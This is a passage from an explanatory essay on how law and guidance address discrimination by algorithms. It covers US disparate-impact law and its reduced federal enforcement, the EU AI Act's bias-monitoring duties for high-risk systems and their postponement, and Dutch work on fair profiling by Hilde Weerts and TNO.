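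Employment law also covers cases in which nobody can isolate the cause. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a worker who claims disparate impact must normally identify the particular practice responsible. But if the worker shows that the elements of the employer's decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. Workers can therefore challenge an emergent disparity, at least when it arises within a single employer.

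The federal government has moved away from disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own. Title VII remains in force, so workers can still sue, and states such as Illinois have their own laws. But a rejected applicant rarely has the figures needed to show a disparity, whereas a federal agency can demand them. Agencies that pursue only disparate treatment will mostly miss unfairness that nobody intended.

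### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes both kinds of duty. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system, must examine the training and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. This input rule would require a provider to notice, for example, that a collection of photographs contained few women with darker skin.

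Once the system is in use, the provider must collect and analyse information about its performance throughout its life. The organisation using it must monitor how it operates and inform the provider and the authorities if it presents a risk. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased results influence later inputs.

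These duties come closer to the output view, but the Act does not specify a fairness metric or which groups to compare. A provider could monitor accuracy carefully and still miss a gap between groups that appears only after staff have acted on the results. The Act also divides the work between provider and user, so the provider may depend on the user to learn what happened to people.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

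### Dutch guidance on profiling

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which will help protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, asked the computer scientist Hilde Weerts whether fairness metrics match the legal meaning of discrimination. She concluded that the two overlap, but that metrics alone cannot prove or prevent discrimination. According to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site), a metric can show that an algorithm selects more men than women, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference, which population to compare with, or what happens to the women who lose out.

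Weerts also criticises developers who simply instruct an algorithm to select equal numbers of men and women. There are "a billion ways to achieve that", and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. The invented employer that bid for only half of the men, and so advertised its job to no mothers, made this mistake. The institute recommends that a legal expert, a specialist in the field and a data scientist carry out the analysis together. It also concluded from the report that regulators need to look beyond bias in the data.

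Weerts doubts that anyone can completely prevent discrimination in algorithms, partly because discrimination can be established only after it has occurred. This limits what hazard analysis can achieve. An organisation can remove a known route to discrimination in advance, but it still has to check afterwards what happened to people.

In June 2026, TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) announced a Dutch guideline that covers both stages. TNO, a research organisation, helped to write it with public bodies, universities and campaign groups, 35 organisations in all. The guideline is largely a checklist for algorithms that select people for checks or support. Organisations have to consider the algorithm's purpose and context, its data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability, so the guideline covers inputs as well as results.

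One minimum check is to compare the people the algorithm selects with the population. If 10% of the population has a migration background, roughly 10% of those selected should too. If the difference is significant, the organisation must justify it or change its approach, much as an employer must justify a breach of the four-fifths rule.

The student-grant checks show what this could achieve. Assuming again that background made no difference within each cluster, about 19% of students had a non-European migration background, compared with about 27% of those rated high-risk. That difference would have required an explanation. The AI Act might not have helped, because people wrote the scoring rule by hand and, as TNO points out, many simple rule-based algorithms fall outside the Act.

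But the guideline is voluntary, and Cor Veenman, a scientist at TNO, says it "does not act as a referee". The organisation running the algorithm decides whether its own explanation is good enough. In the student-grant case, DUO would have made that decision, and it had not properly investigated earlier warnings.
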